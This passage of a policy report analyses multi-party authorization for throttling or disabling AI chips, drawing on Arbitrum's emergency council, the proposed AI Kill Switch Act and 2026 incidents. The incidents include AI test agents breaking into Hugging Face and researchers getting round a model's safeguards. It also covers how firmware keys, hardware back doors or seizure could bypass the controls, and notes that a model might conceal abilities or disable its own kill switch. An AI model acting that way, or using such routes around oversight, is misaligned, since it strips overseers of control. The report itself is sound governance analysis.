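| Software fault, October 2025 | Council notified | 2 hours 7 minutes |
| Freeze after the Kelp theft, April 2026 | Day of the theft | About two to three days |
| Flaw in the voting system, May 2026 | Council notified | 66 hours 26 minutes |
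| Freeze after the Binance theft, October 2026 | First withdrawals | 4 hours 3 minutes |

The Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2025) gives the most detailed timeline. Arranging a call took 22 minutes, and 11 of the 12 members could join. Arbitrum's engineers needed another 63 minutes to share the change with them, and the members checked, signed and executed it in 42 minutes.

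The May 2026 action was much slower overall, but its last stage took almost as long. According to the Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) of 24 May, the change was ready after nearly 66 hours and in force 40 minutes later. The flaw could have stopped token holders from passing important changes, but nobody had to hurry because an attacker's message would have spent seven days in a queue where the council could intercept it.

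If council members respond independently with exponentially distributed times, as in the earlier examples, collecting nine of 12 signatures takes 1.27 times the average response time. A 40-minute wait then implies an average response time of about half an hour. If states responded as quickly, getting approval from three of five would take about 25 minutes instead of 1.57 hours. This estimate is optimistic because it is based on two cases in which the members knew a request was coming.

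Engineers also prepared these changes for the members, who would face the same danger as Bybit's signers if they didn't examine them. The Foundation reports that members independently verified the October 2025 change. This verification probably took some of the 42 minutes, and a chip authority should allow time for it.

*Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) examines 52 interventions in cryptocurrency systems whose timing could be verified. Where a fixed group of key holders could act, the median time to contain an incident was about 30 minutes. Councils with delegated powers took 60 to 90 minutes, and votes took days or weeks.

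The key holders contained 38% of incidents, compared with 54% for the councils. The sample includes only nine council cases, and the two groups may have faced different problems, so the difference doesn't show that deliberation helps. Votes had the highest success rate, 88%, but there were only five, mostly attempts to recover money after the immediate danger had passed.

Single companies can act even faster than councils. Tether and Circle issue digital dollars and can freeze them without anyone else's signature. Both did so within about 40 minutes of the main withdrawal from Binance's Ethereum wallet, according to TRM's timeline in Live Trading News' *Binance*. Arbitrum's council acted three hours and 44 minutes after that withdrawal. The companies' freezes came too late to interrupt the main theft, but they kept the thieves from spending some of what they had taken. If an AI system could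 do serious harm in 20 minutes, a chip authority that acted only as fast as these companies would also be too late to prevent it.

### Was the April freeze legitimate?

On 18 April 2026 thieves took about $292 million from Kelp, a cryptocurrency service. Its bridge relied on a single verifier, according to CryptoPotato's *Arbitrum Freezes $70 Million in ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit*. The thieves moved 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million, to an address on Arbitrum. Arbitrum's emergency council temporarily changed a program so that the council could send an instruction in the thieves' name. It used that instruction to move the ether to a frozen address, then restored the original program. Only a vote by token holders could release the money.

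The constitution's example of a security emergency is a critical vulnerability that threatens one of the DAO's own networks. Kelp's bridge was not part of Arbitrum, and Arbitrum was working normally. The constitution introduces its example with "such as", so other cases may qualify, but the theft is harder to fit under the rule than the two software faults. The council used a power meant for protecting the network to recover a user's property.

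Replies to the Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (21 April 2026) mostly welcomed the result, but several people asked who may request a freeze, what evidence the council needs and what would stop it from using the same technique against an innocent person. Other critics argued on social media that a network whose council can freeze money is not decentralised.

Griff Green, a council member, replied that the group had debated the technical, practical, ethical and political questions for many hours. Bitcoinist's *Arbitrum Acts Fast* (2026) infers from the nine votes in favour that the council was divided. But nine is the minimum required for approval, so the other three members may not have needed to sign.

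The freeze was easier to impose than to lift. In May, 91% of votes supported releasing the money to a fund for the theft's victims, according to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026). But a court had already restricted the transfer because people with unpaid judgments against North Korea claimed the money. Bankless' *Arbitrum DAO approves 70m ETH release despite court imposed restraining order* reports that the remaining steps would have taken about 35 days even without the court order.

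The October freeze was also much faster to impose than to undo. Imposing it took four hours. Binance asked for its money back on 5 November, and voting was due to end on 4 December, according to Coin Insider's *Arbitrum Vote Could Return Frozen Binance Hack Assets*. Another 18 days of delays would follow, so the money could be returned around 22 December at the earliest, 53 days after the freeze. A court in Abu Dhabi had also issued an injunction. Binance offered to cover the council members' legal costs, and officials who sign chip commands might want the same protection.

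### Fast powers that expire

Many systems therefore combine a fast power to pause with a slower process for permanent changes. In October 2026 Arbitrum's council stopped people from activating new programs of one type after attacks on such programs became more sophisticated. Existing programs kept running, and the Foundation said it would work with token holders on reopening activations, according to Asianet Newsable's *Arbitrum's ARB Extends Weekly Slide After Security Council Takes Emergency Action*. The council chose to keep the action narrow, though its nine signatures could have authorized a much larger change.

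The Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which gives cryptocurrency addresses readable names, has a council that can cancel a harmful proposal but cannot propose or amend one, according to ENS's *Security Council*. An attacker who controlled the council could obstruct decisions but not take the organisation's money. After two years, anyone can end the council's power, as alextnetto.eth sets out in *[EP5.7] [Social] Security Council*.

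Elem and Talmon describe a case in which a time limit backfired. Balancer, a cryptocurrency exchange, let its team pause a pool of money only within a fixed period after the pool was created. When attackers struck in November 2025, the team could pause the newer pools but not the older ones, whose period had run out. For chips, it may be safer to let each emergency measure expire while keeping the power to order another. Elem and Talmon also warn that temporary measures can become permanent through repeated renewal, citing Israel's state of emergency, which has continued since 1948.

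They compare designs by expected cost:

expected cost = S + Σ p × (T × d + B)

S is the harm from merely having the power, such as lost trust. For each kind of incident, p is its probability, T is the time needed to contain it, d is the damage per hour, and B is the disruption the intervention causes. Cutting T from 42 days to two hours reduces the damage by a factor of about 500, which explains why users accept an emergency council despite a higher S.

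Elem and Talmon count B only once, however long the pause lasts. For AI chips, B would have to grow with the length of the pause, because a hospital that loses its chips for a month suffers far more than one that loses them for an hour. This is a reason to keep emergency measures short.

### Throttling first and disabling later

The graded licences described earlier require four of five signatures for full speed and three for one-fifth speed, so any two states can already slow a chip by refusing to sign. But those states can keep it slow for as long as they like.

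An automatic limit would fix this. When a chip's last four-signature licence ran out, the chip would slow down for 48 hours, then accept three signatures for full speed during the next 30 days. After that, the four-signature rule would return. Two hostile states could then slow the chips for two days in every 32, and the owners would lose 5% of their computing. If a third state agreed that the danger was real and also refused to sign, the chips would stop completely.

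A drawback of the limit is that three captured states could run their own chips at full speed after two days, whereas the original graded rule requires four. The chips would also need a protected clock, which FlexHEG includes but Petrie's embedded off-switch does not. And 48 hours may be too short for an investigation, since Arbitrum's council took 66 hours to deal with the flaw in May. A seven-day slowdown would allow more time but could deprive owners of up to 15% of their computing.

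Permanent disablement should have the longest delay, since nobody can correct a mistake afterward. In the table, that delay is 42 days, the same as Arbitrum's. The first two measures would take effect as soon as a chip's current licence expired.

| Measure | States needed | Notice | When it ends | Captor's chance of imposing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow to a fifth of full speed | 2 refuse | None | After 48 hours | 8.1% |
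| Stop | 3 refuse | None | When three states sign again | 0.86% |
| Disable permanently | 4 sign an order | 42 days | Never | 0.046% |

The long notice period would do little harm in an emergency, because three states could keep the chips stopped while they considered whether to destroy them.

Delivering the order is a bigger problem because the owner could block it, as with any stop command. Designers could instead make a chip disable itself after a year without a licence, but that would also destroy chips in storage or in a country cut off by war.

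States might do better to leave out permanent disablement. A chip without a licence is already unusable unless its owner breaks the lock, and a destructive command gives anyone trying to seize control of the system another target. MakerDAO, a cryptocurrency lending system, has abandoned its last-resort procedure for shutting itself down and returning users' money. Elem and Talmon attribute this to the risk of malicious use and the difficulty of unwinding the whole system.

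## The shutdown powers proposed and used in the United States in 2026

In June 2026 a single US official took two AI models offline worldwide with one letter, whereas Arbitrum's council needs nine signatures to act in an emergency. A bill introduced in July would authorize another official to order such shutdowns. These powers apply to AI models, the programs that run on AI chips, rather than to the chips themselves.

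### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would require large AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to shut those systems down.

The bill covers AI systems whose development took computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It applies only if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the revenue requirement would exempt a new model until at least the year after its release. The secretary could close this gap, because the bill requires the secretary to update both definitions within 90 days and every year after that.

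The secretary could issue an emergency order only after a "covered incident", which means any of the following:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
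- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the second trigger requires harm, so the secretary could act before anyone is hurt. But an incident must already have occurred, so a credible warning alone would not be enough for an order.

Companies would have to be able to stop running a system, cut off all its users, suspend particular accounts and shut it down completely. The secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as reducing the system's computing power, disabling one of its abilities or moving its users to an earlier version. Reducing a system's computing power has much the same effect as throttling its chips. The bill doesn't name such a reduction among the actions an emergency order may include, but the list is not exhaustive, and any order must be proportionate to the incident.

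The secretary would issue an order through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would then carry out the order itself. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, Homeland Security would have no direct access to the company's servers. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), warn users where possible and confirm that it had complied. Officials would check compliance through audits, inspections or other technical reviews.

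A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours but would have to obey the order in the meantime. No answer within five days would count as a refusal. The company could also petition a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court's decision and no expiry date for the order, so a mistaken shutdown could last for months.

Fines could reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, even the larger fine would be only about 15% of daily revenue. The Attorney General could also take the company to court. A company could pay the fines and keep its chips running, but this would be harder if the chips needed a licence to run.

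As of 26 November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The legislative tracker PolicyRisk shows that members of both parties had cosponsored it by early October, but lists no roll-call votes. Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before the newly elected members take office in January.

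### Consultation and consent

The secretary would have to consult two other officials but could order a shutdown even if both objected. Under a consent rule, their objections would block the shutdown.

The table compares three rules, using the same invented 10% chance that a captor controls any one official.

| Rule | Chance the captor can order a wrongful shutdown | Chance the captor can block a justified one |
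|---|---|---|
| The secretary decides after consulting the other two | 10% | 10% |
| Any two of the three must consent | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three must consent | 0.1% | 27% |

These figures overstate how much protection consent would give, because the president can dismiss all three officials. Capturing the president could therefore be enough to satisfy any of these rules. Protection would require consent from someone the president cannot dismiss, such as a judge, a congressional committee or another country's government.

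Consultation can also take longer than letting any two of the three officials approve the order. If each official takes two hours on average to respond, an order takes an average of 3.67 hours when the secretary waits for both advisers, and 1.67 hours when any two officials can approve it. The bill doesn't specify how long the secretary must wait for advice, though, so two short phone calls might be enough.

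The advisers could correct a factual mistake or record their objections for the appeals court, but without a veto they could not stop a secretary determined to misuse the power.

### Other proposals in Congress and California

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would also require advanced AI models to have a kill switch, but companies would decide when to use it. On 16 September Kennedy tried to fast-track the bill by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. Rand Paul objected and proposed a committee to study the risks instead, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Leaving the decision to companies would prevent a government from misusing the switch, but a company might hesitate to turn off a product that earns it billions.

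The FRONTIER Act is a House bill mainly about audits of AI companies, but it would also let a single official, the commerce secretary, suspend or restrict a company's AI development. The secretary could do so if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order on 18 September after reports that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had defeated companies' security measures. The order asked two state agencies to recommend by 16 November how the law could require a kill switch, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The order itself, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), does not impose one. Newsom had vetoed a bill in 2024 that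 would have required one.

Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reports that, under the new proposal, an independent organisation would regularly verify that the switch works. The organisation would have no say in its use. A multi-party chip system would need similar tests, because valid signatures are useless if the chip doesn't respond to them.

### The letter that took two models offline

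Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick halted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two products from the AI developer Anthropic, without a kill-switch law. On 12 June he signed a letter requiring the company to obtain an export licence before it gave any foreign national access to either product. Both used the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while a small group of cybersecurity partners used Mythos, which had fewer safeguards.

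| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm Eastern Time | Anthropic receives the letter, and announces the same day that it is removing access for everyone |
| 26 June | Lutnick allows some US organisations to use Mythos again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |

The restriction applied to foreign nationals everywhere, including those who worked for Anthropic in the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users, including Americans.

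Users abroad waited longest for access. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the exemption of 26 June applied only to Mythos and covered certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable's users outside the United States had no access for almost 19 days, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating with the government about access to Mythos for its international partners.

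The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable's safeguards. They prompted the model to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that several less capable models could do the same. The company had an interest in minimising the problem, but it also trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to proactively detect and address security risks, according to a letter that the German broadcaster DW describes.

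The letter's legal basis was uncertain. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department had long held that using software remotely, without receiving the technology itself, was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department authority over remote access, which suggests it may not have already had that authority. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter, but Anthropic complied immediately, so both models went offline long before any court could rule.

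In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models but objected that this directive did not follow a transparent, fair and clear process set out in law.

If the order had needed consent from three of five countries, the United States would have had to convince two others. That might have taken hours or days, but the governments of some affected users would have had a vote. Under a different rule, Lutnick could have acted alone for seven days but needed consent for any extension. Without that consent, the suspension would have ended on 19 June, 12 days before access returned.

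Multi-party authorization rules would have to apply to the legal order itself. Requiring three of five parties to approve chip licences would not have protected Fable's users, because Anthropic turned off the service while the chips could still run.

### How long the Hugging Face response took

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its AI agents when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents used GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them.

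Suppose that stopping the agents had also required the approval of any three of five states, with the two-hour average response time used earlier.

| Stage | Approximate time | Delay from the signing rule |
|---|---|---|
| The attack | 2 to 3 days | None, since nobody had asked for a stop |
| End of the attack to disclosure | 3 days | None |
| Disclosure to OpenAI's discovery | 4 days | None |
| Decision to stop the agents | Not public | 1.57 hours |

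Collecting the signatures would have added less than 1% to the nine days between the start of the attack and OpenAI's discovery. Before then, the states would not have known whose chips to stop. They could have halted every large AI data centre as a precaution, but that would have shut down many innocent companies without identifying the culprit.

Checking evidence could take much longer than signing. If each state needed two days on average to examine OpenAI's records for itself, collecting three approvals would take about a day and a half. The states could shorten the wait by agreeing beforehand on what evidence justifies a temporary stop, and by arranging for their experts to see a company's records at the same time.

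The AI Kill Switch Act would do little to speed up detection. It would give a company 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. If OpenAI had found out on 20 July and used the full period, Homeland Security would have received the report on 4 August, 24 days after the attack began. Shortening this deadline to one day would save far more time than removing two signatories.

If someone had raised the alarm at the start of the attack, the licence lifetime would have mattered more. With 24-hour licences and evenly spread expiry times, a three-of-five refusal would have stopped the last chip after about 26 hours. With week-long licences, 58% of the chips would still have been running when the attack ended after three days.

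### Attacks that take minutes

The July dates don't show how quickly the agents did damage once they had found a way in. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 agents took part in the attack. Hundreds of agents can try different routes at once, at any hour. A later attack could be over before officials join a call, as most of the Binance theft was.

The table shows the chance of getting approval within 20 minutes, again assuming independent and exponentially distributed response times. It leaves out the time needed to detect the attack and carry out the order.

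| Average response time of each official | One particular official | Three particular officials | Any three of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 15% | 0.4% | 2.8% |
| 20 minutes | 63% | 25% | 74% |
| 5 minutes | 98% | 95% | 99.99% |

If each official can usually answer within the deadline, requiring approval from any three of five is more reliable than relying on one, because two can fail to answer. With slower officials, the quorum makes a timely response less likely. A government that wanted to respond in 20 minutes would therefore gain more from keeping officers on duty than from giving one person all the power.

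Even a five-minute response would be too slow for an agent that needs only a minute to act. The company's own monitoring software would have to stop such an agent automatically, and officials could decide later whether it may restart. The AI Kill Switch Act would not require a company to wait for permission before stopping its own system. A chip authority should also let companies do this without permission, and require signatures only to force a shutdown when a company refuses or to allow a restart.

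### Arguments over the bill

Supporters argue that safety shouldn't depend on a company's goodwill. A statement published by Rep. Ted Lieu's office points out that no law guarantees that developers can shut down their most powerful systems. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that companies should never release advanced models without a reliable off switch. Another supporter expects customers to trust AI systems with more important work if developers can stop those systems.

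Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, doubts that the government could use the power quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he says misuse or unforeseen problems are far more likely. The July timeline supports his doubt about speed, since the government could not have acted before someone identified the agents. But the bill would also require companies to prepare for a shutdown, which could help them act before officials do.

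Thierer also warns of a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the legal minimum and stop there. Regular tests of the switch could raise that minimum but would not give companies a reason to exceed it.

Paul objected that the Senate bill's requirement was so broad that it could affect search engines and medical software. The House bill's cost and revenue thresholds partly address this concern. A hospital could still depend on a covered model, which is presumably why the secretary would have to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the rules.

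Neither of the year's two best-known cases clearly fits the bill's triggers, although its sponsors cited both. In June, Fable did what a user had cleverly asked it to do, and there was no sign that it had sabotaged a shutdown, concealed anything or pursued a goal of its own. In July, the agents were in a test, and Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The government could argue that the test ended when the agents broke out, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. OpenAI could reply that "other structured testing" has no such limit. The drafters could settle this by extending the bill to any test that affects outsiders.

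DW points out that the government would still depend on profit-seeking companies to cooperate. Inspections and fines give companies a reason to do so, but they work after the fact. Semafor raises a harder objection, that a capable model might copy itself elsewhere or disable the switch. The bill would count such sabotage as an incident and allow an emergency order, but ordering the company to use the switch would not help if it no longer worked. A backup would have to work from outside the model, through the power supply or the chips.

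### Cutting access, power or licences

Blocking users is quick because a company can do it from its own servers. It would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because those agents were running inside OpenAI's own evaluation, so OpenAI had to stop the agents themselves. Neither method works on copies of the model on someone else's computers.

Cutting the power to a data centre stops every program there, including unrelated work and any programs that don't respond to commands, but it doesn't affect other data centres. The operator can do this from inside the building. A government can tell the electricity company to disconnect the site, but batteries and generators may keep it running, so officials might have to send people in.

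| Method | Who can do it | What it stops | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block users | The company | Outside use of the model | The model can keep running internally |
| Stop the model | The company | All use on the company's systems | Copies elsewhere keep running |
| Cut the power | The operator, or the government where the site is | Everything at the site | Backup power, and harm to other work |
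| Refuse chip licences | Enough states to block a renewal | Every chip that needs a licence | Chips run until their licences expire |

The last two methods could work together. Under Petrie's embedded design, a chip needs a new licence after a power cut. With a three-of-five rule, the state hosting a data centre could cut the power within minutes in an emergency without asking anyone, but it could not secretly restart the chips, because two other states would have to sign first.

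This would also make blackouts more dangerous. Normally, three hostile states that refuse to sign have to wait for a data centre's licences to expire before its chips shut down. If a storm or a saboteur cut the power first, the three states could keep the chips off without waiting. Battery power for each chip's allowance counter would prevent this, but would also let the host state restart the chips without new signatures.

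## How one actor could control the chips without the required signatures

A rule that requires three of five parties to sign a command restrains only actors who need those signatures to control the chips. Manufacturers and governments already have most of the powers needed to bypass it. The company that writes a chip's firmware may be able to change the signature check, and the government of the country where the chip is located can send police to the building. Governments can also pressure the signatories or routinely use an emergency procedure that requires fewer signatures.

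### The manufacturer's firmware key

Many processors run only firmware signed by the manufacturer, a feature called secure boot. Nvidia's H100 has it, according to Ansari. The manufacturer needs the signing key to repair faults after sale, but the same key may let it install firmware that ignores the states' signatures. Petrie's embedded off-switch puts the signature check in the circuits, where new firmware could not remove it. New firmware could still disable the chip, even if every state had signed its licence.

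Suppose, for illustration, that one actor has a 10% chance of controlling the manufacturer and the same chance of controlling each of the five states. If stopping the chips requires any three states, the actor has a 0.86% chance of being able to do it. If the manufacturer can also stop them alone, that chance rises to 10.8%, slightly higher than the 10% chance if one regulator held the only key.

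More than one company may be able to control the chips without the required signatures. Petrie and Aarne point out that several manufacturers make the components on each AI accelerator, so someone could add safeguards to existing chips through a component's firmware without the main designer's help. A component maker might be able to interfere with the chips in the same way.

The states could prevent the manufacturer from changing the firmware alone by requiring their own signatures on updates too. A chip would then accept an update only if the manufacturer and any three states had signed it. However, an urgent security repair would have to wait for three governments to examine it.

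Examining an update is hard when the chip's design is a trade secret. Petrie and Aarne therefore want FlexHEG's guarantee processor to have a published design that outsiders can check. Any secret command to the AI chip would have to pass through this processor, so this is a good defence against remote commands. It would not stop a hidden timer inside the AI chip, because a timer needs no command.

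Nvidia's location-tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, already covers more than 100,000 chips and provides data for audits by the US Commerce Department, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. A quorum that controlled only licences would have no authority over a channel like this.

### Inspecting finished chips

A published design doesn't prove that the factory followed it. Ansari thinks a state could open and alter individual chips in a specialised laboratory, but that doing this to thousands would cost too much. He thinks the more serious threat is that a state might insert a back door during design, manufacture or packaging, because the change would reach an entire production run.

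Inspectors could look for such changes by choosing chips at random and cutting them open. The fewer chips the attacker altered, the more the inspectors would need to open. If 1,000 chips in a batch of 100,000 have a back door, a sample of about 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 100 do, the inspectors would have to destroy about 3,000 chips, or 3% of the batch, for the same chance.

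If every chip has the back door, the first one inspectors open will contain it, but it will be hard to recognise. Opening more chips helps little if the inspectors don't know what to look for. A hidden circuit the size of one of Petrie's security blocks would use one two-millionth of an H100's transistors. O'Gara and colleagues warn that the growing complexity of chips makes malicious circuits harder to find.

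Ansari cites an auditing framework whose highest level includes destructive tests of hardware samples. Its designers say that level is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Sampling therefore defends reasonably well against someone who alters part of a batch, but poorly against a manufacturer that hides something in the design every unit shares.

Rival states have the strongest motive to search each other's chips thoroughly. But a state that finds a back door might keep it secret and use it. At least two states that distrust each other should therefore examine every sample, and each should choose some of the chips itself so that the manufacturer can't supply specially prepared ones.

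### The state that hosts the data centre

Any government can shut down a data centre on its own territory by cutting the power or occupying the building. It can also order a company to turn off a service, as the United States did with Anthropic in June 2026. Foreign signatories protect a data centre's owner from a remote shutdown by another state, but they cannot prevent the local government from taking these steps.

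Very few governments could take physical control of most of the world's AI computing. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has about three quarters of the total performance of the world's large AI computing clusters and China about 15%. It also cites a 2024 survey that found public cloud data centres with the relevant chips in only 30 countries. If the United States were one of five signatories, it would have one of the five votes on licences but could still switch off most of the computing by force. A country that rented its computing from American data centres would gain little protection from holding its own key.

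The quorum is more useful against a host that wants to run the chips. Suppose a government seizes 100,000 chips to train a forbidden AI model, and the other states refuse to renew the licences. The table shows how much of a planned 90-day run the government could finish, assuming the licences' expiry times are evenly spread and nobody breaks the lock.

| Licence lifetime | Average time a seized chip keeps running | Share of the 90-day run |
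|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 0.6% |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 3.9% |
| 90 days | 45 days | 50% |

Short licences therefore make seizing the chips much less rewarding. With the embedded off-switch, the government would gain nothing by moving the chips to another building, because they lose their allowances when the power goes off.

A host that keeps the chips for years can also try to break the lock. According to Ansari, the security features on existing chips were designed for cloud companies whose customers share machines, and don't protect the processor from physical attack. He argues that protection against a state only needs to make sure tampering leaves evidence, so that other states can respond. That standard is sensible while the host still admits inspectors, but it no longer helps once the host has expelled them and doesn't care whether other states know about the tampering.

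### Verification by rival states

States that don't trust each other's inspectors could all check the same equipment. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose fitting data centres with simple devices built only for verification. The states would also build one data centre whose hardware and software they had all checked. It could analyse confidential evidence from the other data centres and report whether a state had followed the rules, without revealing that state's secrets to its rivals.

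Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules about computation in data centres today, but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, including that developers could spread a training run over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that treaties might have to cover secret military work. Their conclusion should therefore hold up fairly well in difficult circumstances, but it depends on governments making the effort.

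They are less confident about emergencies. They judge that states could not now verify an agreement to detect and respond to AI emergencies, and that after five years states could only "maybe" do so. A chip quorum meant for emergencies would need this kind of agreement.

Mutual verification would help most against secret cheating, because it could reveal altered chips, an undeclared data centre or a state that had bypassed the licence check. But the evidence a state must show to prove its innocence may also expose its military secrets. Harack and colleagues call this the central political problem for some agreements. Verification also adds nothing when a government openly seizes a data centre, because everyone can already see the seizure.

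### Signatories under pressure

An actor can control a key without stealing it by controlling the person who uses it. A government can threaten an official, replace one who refuses to sign, or pass a law that makes signing compulsory. A court can also forbid a signature, much as one delayed the release of money that Arbitrum's council had frozen.

The usual defence is to keep the keys under different legal systems. A judge in state A can order an agency there to sign, but has no direct authority over an agency in state B. How much this helps depends on how the states share out the keys. In the table, capturing a government gives the captor every key in its country, each government has the same invented 10% chance of being captured, and any three keys are enough to authorize a command.

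| How the five keys are distributed | Governments the captor needs | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| All in one country | That one | 10% |
| Three in one country, one in each of two others | The one with three keys | 10% |
| Two, two and one | Any two | 2.8% |
| Two in one country, one in each of three others | The one with two keys and any other, or the other three | 2.8% |
| One in each of five countries | Any three | 0.86% |

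Giving keys to foreign holders doesn't stop one country from acting alone if it keeps enough keys itself. A limit of two keys per country cuts the risk by almost three quarters, and a limit of one cuts it by more than 90%. These figures assume that the governments are independent. One country might threaten another with tariffs, or prosecute a foreign company that does business within its borders, so separate courts are not enough if one country depends heavily on the other.

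If soldiers overthrow the government of state C, they also take over its key. The other states could deny the soldiers a vote by suspending the key until three of those states recognise the new government. But the same rule would let them suspend C's key after an ordinary election if they disliked the winner. The states could reduce this danger by agreeing in advance that a suspension ends after, say, 60 days unless four of them renew it.

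### Agencies of one state or several rival states

The quorum could also be made up of agencies within one state, such as a technology regulator, the defence ministry and a court. The table compares this arrangement with a quorum of rival states, where both require three of five signatures.

| Attempt to take control | Five agencies in one state | Five rival states |
|---|---|---|
| A thief steals one key | Fails | Fails |
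| One agency head acts alone | Fails | Fails |
| A national leader orders every agency under his or her command to sign | Succeeds if three agencies obey | Fails, because the leader has only one key |
| One state tries to disable a rival's chips | Succeeds if its own agencies agree | Fails unless two other states agree |
| Three states combine against a fourth | Not needed, since one state already has the power | Succeeds |
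| The host state cuts the power | Succeeds | Succeeds |

A domestic quorum can protect people from a rogue official and, if some of the agencies are independent, from their own leader, provided the leader obeys the law. It doesn't protect other countries. If state B buys chips that need signatures from five agencies in state A, B still depends on A's goodwill and might reasonably regard the five keys as a single key held by A.

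Rival states are harder for any one government to capture than agencies of the same government, because each state has its own reasons to refuse. They are also likely to be slower, because they may suspect that the evidence is forged or refuse to share their own, while agencies in the same capital can examine it together. If three of the states later form an alliance, their signatures no longer provide three separate judgements.

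The two kinds of quorum can be combined. Suppose each state's key requires any two of three domestic agencies, and a captor has a 10% chance of controlling each agency, independently of the others. The captor has a 2.8% chance of controlling any one state's key and only a 0.02% chance of controlling three of the five keys. If the captor instead takes over whole governments, the domestic layer adds no protection and the chance remains 0.86%.

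### When the emergency procedure becomes routine

States may want an override in case the other signatories are unreachable or an AI system is doing more damage every minute. But if any one of the five states can use it, a captor has a 41% chance of controlling at least one of them. A captor that does could control the chips without the three signatures normally required, for as long as the override lasts.

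Officials are also likely to use the override often, because it lets them stop a data centre in five minutes instead of spending an hour and a half persuading two other governments. If nobody challenges the first few uses, officials may stop asking for the signatures altogether.

Other systems have a mixed record of ending temporary exceptions. Ronin's temporary signing permission stayed in place after it was no longer needed, but the managers of the internet's root key resumed quarterly signing ceremonies after the pandemic.

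An expiry date on a single-state override does little if the same state can immediately start another. Suppose a state may stop the chips alone for seven days and must then wait 30 days before doing so again. One state could keep the chips off 19% of the time, and two states taking turns could keep them off 38% of the time, even though an ordinary stop requires three votes. The waiting period should therefore apply to all the states together, which would limit the total to 19%. A hostile state could then use up the override just before a real emergency, but any three states could still order an ordinary stop.

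The override's scope matters as much as its duration. Letting one state slow chips briefly does limited harm, but letting it license chips without the others' approval would allow data centres to run that the other states want to stop. Letting one state issue licences whenever the others fail to answer would be especially dangerous, because an attacker could then gain sole control by cutting the others' communications.

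### Nvidia's objection and the H20 dispute

Critics object that a remote off-switch makes a chip vulnerable however many keys protect it. The objection became a diplomatic issue on 31 July 2025, when China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip designed to comply with US limits on exports to China. The regulator demanded that Nvidia explain the chip's "backdoor safety risks" and provide supporting documents, according to Tang (2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*). About two weeks earlier, the US government had allowed Nvidia to resume sales of the chip.

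The regulator said unnamed American experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was "already mature", in the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. It also mentioned calls in the US Congress for tracking features on exported chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* reported that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, had wanted to go further that May and prevent chips from starting without the right export licence.

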